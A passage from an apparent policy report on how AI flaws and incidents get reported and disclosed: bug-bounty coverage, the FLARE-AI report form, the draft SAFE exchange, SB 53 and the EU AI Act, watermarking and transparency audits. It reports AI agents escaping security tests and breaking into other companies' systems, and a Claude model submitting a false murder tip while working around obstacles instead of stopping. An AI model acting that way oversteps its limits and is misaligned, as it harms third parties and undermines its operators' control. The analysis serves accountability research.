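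A short program can check that a security.txt file exists, follows the format and hasn't expired. That makes publication easy to enforce. Since 2023, for example, Dutch public bodies have had to publish the file or explain why they don't. But an organisation can pass these checks without ever reading the reports it receives.

### Who takes reports, and about what

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for reporting channels at 264 AI companies. They took the names from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, to avoid businesses that mention AI only in their marketing. For each company, they searched a directory of security.txt files, the platforms that run reward schemes for bug reports, and the web, then checked the company's own site.

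| What the company offers | Share of the 264 |
|---|---|
| Rewards for valid reports (a bug bounty) | 40% |
| Rules for reporting, but no reward | 16% |
| Only a contact address or form | 8% |
| No channel | 36% |

Model providers did much better than average. Only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data-science platforms. Piao and colleagues think those platforms may be harder for outsiders to attack. If adoption means having any channel at all, the leading AI providers already do well.

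Many of these channels are for ordinary software bugs. Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies, including about half of the model providers. The next table shows how often those policies listed each type of flaw as accepted or excluded.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by querying it (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
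| Planting instructions in a model's input (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Getting a model to break its safety rules (jailbreaking) | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

Companies most want to hear about flaws that would cost them money. A copied model means lost intellectual property and a leak of customers' data drives customers away, whereas a chatbot's harmful answer mostly hurts other people. The chemical companies in Responsible Care similarly reduced accidents but not pollution.

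The companies also have technical reasons for the exclusions. Eight wanted evidence of a real effect on security, seven described the behaviour as expected, and five objected that outsiders couldn't reproduce it reliably. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. Security teams pay for faults they can confirm and repair, and intermittent errors, such as a model sometimes inventing a court case, don't fit that process well.

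Flaws excluded from a bug bounty can sometimes be reported elsewhere. Piao and colleagues counted nine companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, that actively encourage reports of AI flaws. Five of the nine run a dedicated channel for them. Google sends abuse risks to a separate reward programme because it says they are "often inherent to product features". Anthropic asks for reports of any safety concern about its Claude models.

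Even so, the channels are narrowest for the most common problems. Piao and colleagues matched 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to companies in their sample. Most of the incidents concerned harmful content, while the companies' policies concentrated on technical faults. The real mismatch may be smaller, because the database draws heavily on news coverage, which favours shocking chatbot answers over less visible data leaks.

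Companies' reporting policies are widening to cover more AI flaws. Tripadvisor made the earliest recorded change in December 2018, when it excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. Seven companies revised their treatment of AI flaws in 2023, and at least twenty did in 2024. Across all years, twice as many changes defined what a company would accept as defined what it would exclude.

### Do the companies answer?

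Piao and colleagues read companies' policies but did not send test reports, so their study measures whether companies adopt policies, not whether they follow them. Of the policies that mention AI, 65% commit the company to a response time, compared with 31% of the others. These commitments range from a firm 90 days to "as soon as possible". In an earlier case that they cite, researchers told several companies that a single invisible character could mislead their language software. They got few replies, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

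Leading AI companies had already pledged voluntarily, at the White House in July 2023, to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later few had done so, according to the Federation of American Scientists, an American policy organisation. Some paid for reports of security bugs, but their terms of service still prohibited independent safety research, so a researcher who reported a flaw risked losing the account used to find it. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection.

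Two thirds of the AI-specific policies that Piao and colleagues read now include a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules, compared with 18% of the other policies. The two-thirds share looks like progress since 2024, although the federation criticised a handful of large companies and the later figure covers 48 companies of all sizes.

### FLARE-AI: one report for many recipients

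A jailbreak that works on one chatbot often works on its rivals, but a report to one company doesn't reach the others. If ten researchers each find a flaw that affects six providers, and each tells only one, ten of the sixty needed warnings will arrive. In 2025 Longpre and Appel called for a standard report form, model legal wording to protect researchers, and a coordination centre to pass each report to everyone affected. FLARE-AI is an attempt to build the form and a system for delivering reports.

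Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Anthropic and Google had one each, and OpenAI had two. The others included incident databases and systems run by public bodies such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Three systems accepted anonymous reports. Only one gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, although a reporter who attaches such an image as evidence may be committing a crime.

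In the summer of 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who file reports asked for short forms, while developers wanted more detail than most forms collect, such as the model version, the product it was running in and the user's location.

The form deals with this conflict by asking for more only when the answers make it relevant. A report goes through four main stages.

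1. **Sorting.** The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intentions use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? A yes to the last question stops the report, and the reporter gets directions to the proper authorities.
2. **Details.** Six fields are compulsory: the reporter's identity, the AI system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. The reporter can fill in up to 30. Questions about attackers appear only if malicious use is plausible, and choosing a product brings up its maker's usage policies, so the reporter can point to the rule that was broken.
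3. **Output.** The software produces a file in JSON-LD, a text format that gives every piece of data a label and links the label to a shared definition. A program at another organisation can then recognise which entry is the AI system and which is the harm, and FLARE-AI can convert the report into the layout that a particular recipient uses.
4. **Routing.** The software suggests recipients. A report about a named model goes to its developer, and the list may also include security agencies and incident databases. The reporter decides who receives it, or downloads the file and sends it by hand. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy.

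When the tool launched in July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it as a demonstration that delivered reports to only "a few organizations", without giving a number. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI advised on the design, but advising on the design does not commit a company to accept reports or act on them.

In the earlier inequality, FLARE-AI mainly reduces the reporter's costs. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. The provider's costs could rise or fall, since a complete report takes less time to process but an easier form will bring in more reports, including bad ones. Routing may also make neglect easier to see, because a provider that ignores a report can't easily claim it never knew if an incident database and two rival developers hold the same report.

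Longpre and colleagues haven't measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs, and they list both as future work. They also expect that connecting systems to it will be easier for large companies than small ones. FLARE-AI solves the format problem well, but its effect on incentives is still largely untested.

### SAFE: companies report on themselves

FLARE-AI depends on somebody outside the company noticing a fault, whereas the Shared AI Findings Exchange would cover failures that the company itself is best placed to see. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organisations, published the draft proposal for the exchange on 4 August 2026, after AI agents had escaped from security tests and broken into other companies' systems.

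According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report three kinds of incident:

- an AI system gets into or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation;
- it breaches confidential information;
- it goes on probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses and keep the evidence, including prompts, the agent's record of its steps and the permissions it held. A company couldn't avoid reporting an event by saying that the agent believed it was in a simulation, because "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable".

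Under the draft, members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. Members would send the exchange a confidential first report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints, and provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

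SAFE is modelled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. Justin Boitano of Nvidia also compared the software that runs an agent, and sees everything it does, to a flight recorder. Pilots use NASA's system partly because the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Flight recorders go to accident investigators, who have legal powers to demand them. SAFE would ask companies for something like flight recorder data, but the draft has no safe harbour like the one pilots get, so a company's confidential report could be used against it in a lawsuit.

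Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that the proposal had met very little pushback. But Nvidia helped to draft it, and the companies with most to report weren't involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all missing when the alliance launched in July (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*). OpenAI and Anthropic were still outside it when the draft appeared, although their models had carried out the best-known break-ins. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked, was one of the drafters.

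Any exchange gives its first members few reports in return for their own, and this gap makes that worse. Suppose AI agents cause 20 serious incidents in a year, 14 of them at the three missing companies. Members would share lessons from only the other six, and each would take a legal risk with every report it filed. The big developers would gain little by joining an exchange that had less information than they did.

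At the start of September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, and the exchange had not begun work. Even if it had, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether members were keeping their promises. The first reports are confidential, and a missing public account could mean that nothing happened, that lawyers advised against publishing, or that the member broke its promise.

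### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police collect information about open cases. Claude submitted the site's tip form, saying it might know something about a murder listed there. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them. They found the tip in the site's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

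Anthropic notified the department on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Two days later it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several such episodes, calls their effects minimal and withholds the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request. The company had also briefed the White House and notified every government agency concerned.

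No outsider could have filed this case through FLARE-AI at the time. The police had a spam message and no reason to connect it with Anthropic, so they couldn't have filled in the required field for the AI system. Outsiders can use a reporting channel only if they can tell that an AI was involved and whose it was.

After 7 October, a police employee or somebody at Anthropic could have filed a report. The first question, whether the flaw had caused harm, is harder than it looks. The spam label kept the tip away from detectives, so the natural answer is no, although Longpre and colleagues' own definition of an incident includes a breach of policy. The answer to the question about bad intentions is yes, because somebody could use an agent to flood a police tip line. Shortened, and with the remaining details filled in for illustration, the report might look like this:

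```
"@type": "flare:AIFlawReport",
"schema:description": "Model sent a false tip to a police website",
"schema:dateCreated": "2026-10-07",
"flare:aiSystem": [{ "name": "Claude Haiku 4.5" }],
"flare:classification": {
  "flare:realWorldHarm": false,
  "flare:maliciousUse": true,
  "flare:csamInvolved": false
}
```

The software would suggest sending the report to Anthropic, since it names Anthropic's model, and perhaps to an incident database. It wouldn't suggest the Philadelphia police, because the routing list consists of developers, agencies, coordinators and databases. Anthropic attributed most of the episodes to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Other developers would gain most from a copy of the report, because their agents may well do the same.

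The first difficulty under SAFE is whether the tip counts. Claude used a public form that anyone may fill in, so it's hard to call this unauthorised access, and Claude breached no confidential information. The tip could qualify as a near miss. If it did, and if the deadlines ran from the day of the event, the timetable would compare with what happened as follows.

| Step in the SAFE draft | Deadline counted from 18 July | What Anthropic did |
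|---|---|---|
| Notify those affected | As soon as possible | Told the police on 7 October, 81 days later |
| Confidential report to the exchange | 23 July | Not a member |
| Preliminary public account | 17 August | Published on 9 October |
| Update on repairs | 16 October | Announced changes to its training on 9 October |

Starting the reporting deadline on the day a company discovers an incident would be fairer, since nobody can report what they haven't noticed. But it would also reward inattention, because a company that seldom reads its agents' logs would seldom be late. SAFE's requirement to preserve evidence helps investigators after a discovery but doesn't make companies look for incidents.

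Anthropic disclosed the tip, even though the police hadn't noticed anything wrong and might never have. That counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which a company stays silent when it has almost no chance of being caught. But Anthropic has a reputation for caution to protect, and it was already under scrutiny after its models' break-ins. It also chose when to publish and how to describe the event. This one disclosure can't show how many similar events other companies have kept secret.

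### Where the law already requires a report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries after a model's weights are stolen or its developer loses control of it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

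Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must report serious incidents without undue delay. These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Article 73 separately sets deadlines for providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. These providers usually have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but only ten for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

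| Scheme | Who reports | First deadline | Does the Philadelphia tip qualify? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | None | Yes | None |
| SAFE (draft) | Members | Four business days | Perhaps, as a near miss | None |
| SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Their developers | Without undue delay | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

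The false tip falls well short of both legal definitions. Even the break-in at Hugging Face, a far more serious event, fell below California's threshold. The laws give companies a strong reason to report disasters but leave the reporting of small failures that might warn of one to voluntary schemes.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to coordinate developers, researchers and databases. It doesn't help a company meet its legal duties, and it doesn't prepare submissions for the EU's AI Office or other regulators, although some of its recipients can pass reports on to them.

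The laws also affect whether companies will volunteer further information. A company that reports a near miss to SAFE creates a document that a regulator might later use to argue that a bigger failure was foreseeable. Companies that report diligently would therefore create more evidence against themselves than companies that ignore their near misses. Lawmakers could remove much of this disincentive by giving companies that promptly report near misses the kind of protection that pilots have, and withholding it from companies that hid what they knew.

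## Audits of what AI providers already disclose voluntarily

AI providers were making voluntary disclosures before anyone proposed FLARE-AI or SAFE. They mark the pictures their systems generate, publish documents about their models and make pledges to governments. Researchers have audited much of this since 2023. Most of these audits counted what companies publish, which is good evidence of adoption but weak evidence that the published statements are true.

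### Marks on AI-generated pictures

An image file can store text, called metadata, alongside its pixels. An AI generator can use metadata to record that it made the image, but anyone can edit that record. C2PA, the provenance standard, adds a cryptographic signature. If someone changes "made with ChatGPT" to "taken with a camera", the signature no longer matches, and checking software reports the problem. Anyone can still delete the whole record, which leaves the image looking like any other.

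A watermark is harder to delete because it is part of the picture. The generator adjusts the pixels in a pattern too faint to see, and a detector built for that pattern can find it. Outsiders need the detector to check for the watermark, and some companies keep it private. Meta, for example, announced an invisible watermark without sharing a detector.

The main audit of these marks, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025), covers 50 widely used image generators. The researchers asked each generator for at least two pictures, one of "A PhD student" and one an obvious deep fake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched the saved files for metadata, ran C2PA's checker and two watermark detectors, looked for visible labels, and read each company's documentation.

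| Type of generator | Tested | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using their own models | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Apps built on another company's named model | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Models and apps hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Apps that don't name their model | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 19 | 9 |

Five of the 19 apps marked only some of their pictures. Twelve used metadata, and five of those signed it under C2PA. Eight used a watermark, including Google's Gemini, which used both. More than 19 apps may mark their pictures, because the researchers couldn't detect secret watermarks. A few apps also had no download button, and saving their pictures another way may have removed the metadata.

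Rijsbosch and colleagues suspect that the big companies mark AI pictures partly for their own benefit. Many of them run social networks or search engines, or train models on material from the web, and unlabelled AI pictures make all of these worse. Visible labels help the public more directly but spoil the picture for the customer, and only two of the ten companies with their own models used them. Five of the nine generators with visible labels let users remove them, in some cases by paying for a subscription.

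Marks also disappear as models pass from one company to another. Stability AI watermarks pictures made in its own tool, but its models produced unmarked pictures when the researchers ran them through Hugging Face's standard test page. A company that adds the mark after generation can't rely on others who use its model to add it too.

Social media platforms often strip metadata, and any disclosure marks in it, from uploaded pictures to save bandwidth and protect privacy, as Rijsbosch and colleagues point out. They tested files that came straight from the generators, so the share of generators whose marks reach social media users is at most their 38%. On a platform that deletes all metadata, only pictures from the eight watermarking generators, or 16% of the sample, would still have a mark in the picture itself. C2PA's fingerprints, which identify a picture by its content, could in principle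 recover the records of a few more. The platform would then have to run the right detector and show its users the result.

### Europe makes marking compulsory

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Those already on the market had until 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The maximum fine is the same as for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. The 2025 audit therefore describes what providers did before the duty applied.

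A voluntary code of practice sets out one way for companies to comply with the requirement to mark their output. About 190 organisations had signed it by the August deadline, including Meta, which had refused to sign the earlier code for general-purpose models. The European Commission promises in *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026) that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. Signing therefore makes enforcement more predictable for companies that must mark their output anyway.

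The law has had its most visible effect on text. Google has watermarked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. OpenAI built a text watermark but decided that year not to release it. Days after the duty took effect, Anthropic disclosed that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark all its text and that users could not opt out. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) examines what outsiders can check about these systems.

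Both companies use SynthID-Text, which steers the model's choice between acceptable words. In a simplified version, a secret key marks half of all words as favoured. A person who writes 200 words will use about 100 favoured ones by chance. The model draws two candidates for each word and keeps a favoured one if there is one, which happens three times in four, so about 150 of its 200 words are favoured. Somebody with the key can count the favoured words, and a person would almost never reach 150 by chance. In computer code there is often only one suitable next word, so both candidates are the same and the count stays near 100.

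Nemecek and colleagues ran the published method on two openly available models. In ordinary prose, the watermark changed quality no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed. In code, one model lost three percentage points of correctness and the other showed no measurable loss, but the detector did hardly better than guessing.

These results apply to the method but may not apply to the versions inside Claude and Gemini, which outsiders can't switch off for comparison. Anthropic also promises that the watermark can't identify a user. The published method carries no information about the user, but a company that gave each customer a different key could trace a text by finding the matching key, and no outside experiment would reveal this. Outsiders could test only one of Anthropic's assurances on the product itself, that the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra billable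 text, and it was true.

After the disclosure, the business press reported that users were cancelling subscriptions. A program that claimed to remove the watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had shown that it worked. OpenAI withheld its own watermark in 2024 partly because of the risk of false accusations. A detector that wrongly flags one human-written essay in a thousand would lead to a thousand false accusations for every million such essays.

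### What companies leave out of their documentation

The broadest audit of documentation is an annual index of how much AI companies publish about their main models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items. Two people scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then object or publish more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

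The average company score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall is partly due to a harder test, since only nine of the 100 items stayed the same and 55 were new. The list of companies also changed, and only seven prepared their own reports, compared with 14 the year before.

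Some companies, however, withdrew information. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing supplier. A year later neither company disclosed the same information for its newer model. Meta listed the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 but published no such list for Llama 4.

The table shows the average share of items that companies disclosed in several of the index's categories.

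| Category | Average share disclosed |
|---|---|
| Protections for products built on the model | 75% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| How the company releases and updates the model | 69% |
| Monitoring after release, including channels for flaw reports | 43% |
| Risks | 32% |
| How the company acquired its training data | 31% |
| Computing power and environmental effects | 26% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
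| Size and make-up of the training data | 15% |

All 13 companies published terms of use and a log of changes, which customers need and which help the company in a dispute. Twelve published test results for their model's abilities, but only four published results on its risks at the time of release. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so customers can't tell how many of the test answers a model was trained on. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data.

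### Testing the reasons for silence

Wan and colleagues also collected the companies' explanations. For 27 items, Anthropic's entry describes the information as proprietary, citing competition and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons, saying that exact figures for computing power could help rivals reconstruct its methods and that details of training sources could help an attacker plant harmful text in them.

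Companies can reasonably cite security to withhold a list of websites they are about to crawl. The argument is much weaker for the total size of the data or the mix of languages, which give an attacker no target. Security should matter most for the measures that protect a model from theft, yet Anthropic, Google and six other companies published enough about these to earn the point. Security therefore justifies some of the gaps, but companies can often describe a sensitive subject in general terms without much danger.

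Competition explains more, since the models that probably took the most computing power come from the companies that disclose least about it. IBM's openness is consistent with this. The company puts the cost of its audited model at about $10 million, so it has fewer secrets that a leading developer would pay for.

But competition can't easily explain why DeepSeek and Alibaba, which give their models away, publish little about their training data. Copyright lawsuits are a likelier reason, since plaintiffs could use a list of sources as evidence. Wan and colleagues mention these suits as a reason companies across the industry keep their data secret.

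Customers' needs also seem to matter. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which share the risk when they build products on a model. The four business-focused companies in the index averaged 68. All four prepared their own reports, which tends to raise scores, but so did Google, Meta and OpenAI, which averaged about 35. The sample is small, however, and the fourth business-focused company, Amazon, scored only 39.

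### The 2023 pledges to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence of each. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

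| Promise | Average score or share of companies |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and pictures (the eight companies that make them) | 84% |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Share information about risks through such a forum | 7 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft | 17% |

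Every company passed the item on forums by belonging to a consortium that a US government institute had set up. Far fewer passed the items that required them to share something. Piao and colleagues found that nearly all model providers have some channel for reporting flaws, but the score for rewarding those reports is low because the pledge was to offer bounties that cover AI systems.

The 17% score for protecting weights is the hardest to interpret. Eleven companies scored zero, but a company can guard its weights well without describing how, or earn the point by describing good measures that it applies badly. Apart from one pledge on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish anything about their compliance, so Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some may have kept promises without leaving public evidence.

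Vague wording also made the scoring generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of items. The scores also don't measure what the pledges achieved, because many companies were already testing their models or paying for bug reports and might have continued without the pledges.

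The same problem affects the commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks that define which risks they would find intolerable. The transparency index partly checks this with an item on risk thresholds, which seven of its 13 companies passed. Mistral and xAI had signed in Seoul but did not pass. *Silent Revision* (2026) examines how published frameworks can change without notice. An audit that checks only once whether a framework exists can therefore miss a promise that a company later weakens. For future pledges, Wang and colleagues recommend precise wording and a public report from each company, for example after six months, on what it has done.

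### Agents that identify themselves

Voluntary disclosure is much rarer among AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents from public sources, as of 31 December 2025. For 21 of the 30 agents, it found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Companies that sell tools for building agents generally leave this disclosure to their customers.

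Websites have trouble recognising agents too. Only seven of the 30 agents publish both a stable name and their network addresses, which a site needs to spot an impostor. Six use names like the Chrome browser's and connect from home or local addresses, so their visits look like a person's. One company, Browser Use, advertises its agent's ability to get past systems that block bots.

Cryptographic signatures could solve the problem of false names. OpenAI signs each request from ChatGPT Agent with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which a website can use to check the signature. An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature. The IETF has standardised the technique as RFC 9421, but ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents that used it.

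Signing proves who sent a request but not that the agent will follow the site's rules. Developers also benefit from signing only if websites treat signed visitors better, and many sites refuse agents that identify themselves. If large companies that filter web traffic, such as Cloudflare, admitted signed agents and blocked anonymous ones, developers would have a much stronger reason to sign.

Staufer and colleagues relied on documents and did not test the agents, so an agent with no documented disclosure may still identify itself in use. They gave every developer four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety.

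### Why companies keep some promises and break others

Companies are deterred from disclosing mostly by what rivals or claimants' lawyers might do with the information, and less by the effort of writing it down. A company can state the size of its training data in one sentence, yet only five of the 13 companies in the transparency index did. Companies have nearly perfect scores on promises that carry neither risk, such as joining a forum or publishing terms of use.

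Visibility has a weaker effect than the theory suggested, though some evidence fits the theory. The big image generators mark their pictures, and anyone can check for a C2PA record with a free tool, while few companies publish anything about how they protect their model weights, which outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers, whose visits site owners can see in their logs, also obeyed robots.txt in the experiments. But companies leave dozens of entries in the index blank every year, even though everyone can see which ones. For visibility to change what companies do, outsiders have to notice an omission and act on it, for example by buying from a competitor.

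Businesses want documentation for the models they build on, while many consumers want unmarked images and text. AI providers are therefore more likely to honour a disclosure protocol that serves their own customers than one that protects people who see the output later.

The timing of Anthropic's watermark suggests that an approaching law can lead a company to adopt a watermark its customers dislike, although Google acted two years before it had to. The transparency index is weaker evidence. Companies that had signed the EU's code for general-purpose models scored 11 points higher than those that hadn't, but the code appeared halfway through the scoring, so the gap probably reflects which companies chose to sign. A better test will be the AI Act's requirement to publish a summary of training data, which regulators have been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. Wan and colleagues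 matched the index's data items to the official template for that summary, so later editions can show whether the law has led companies to disclose the information they had left out.
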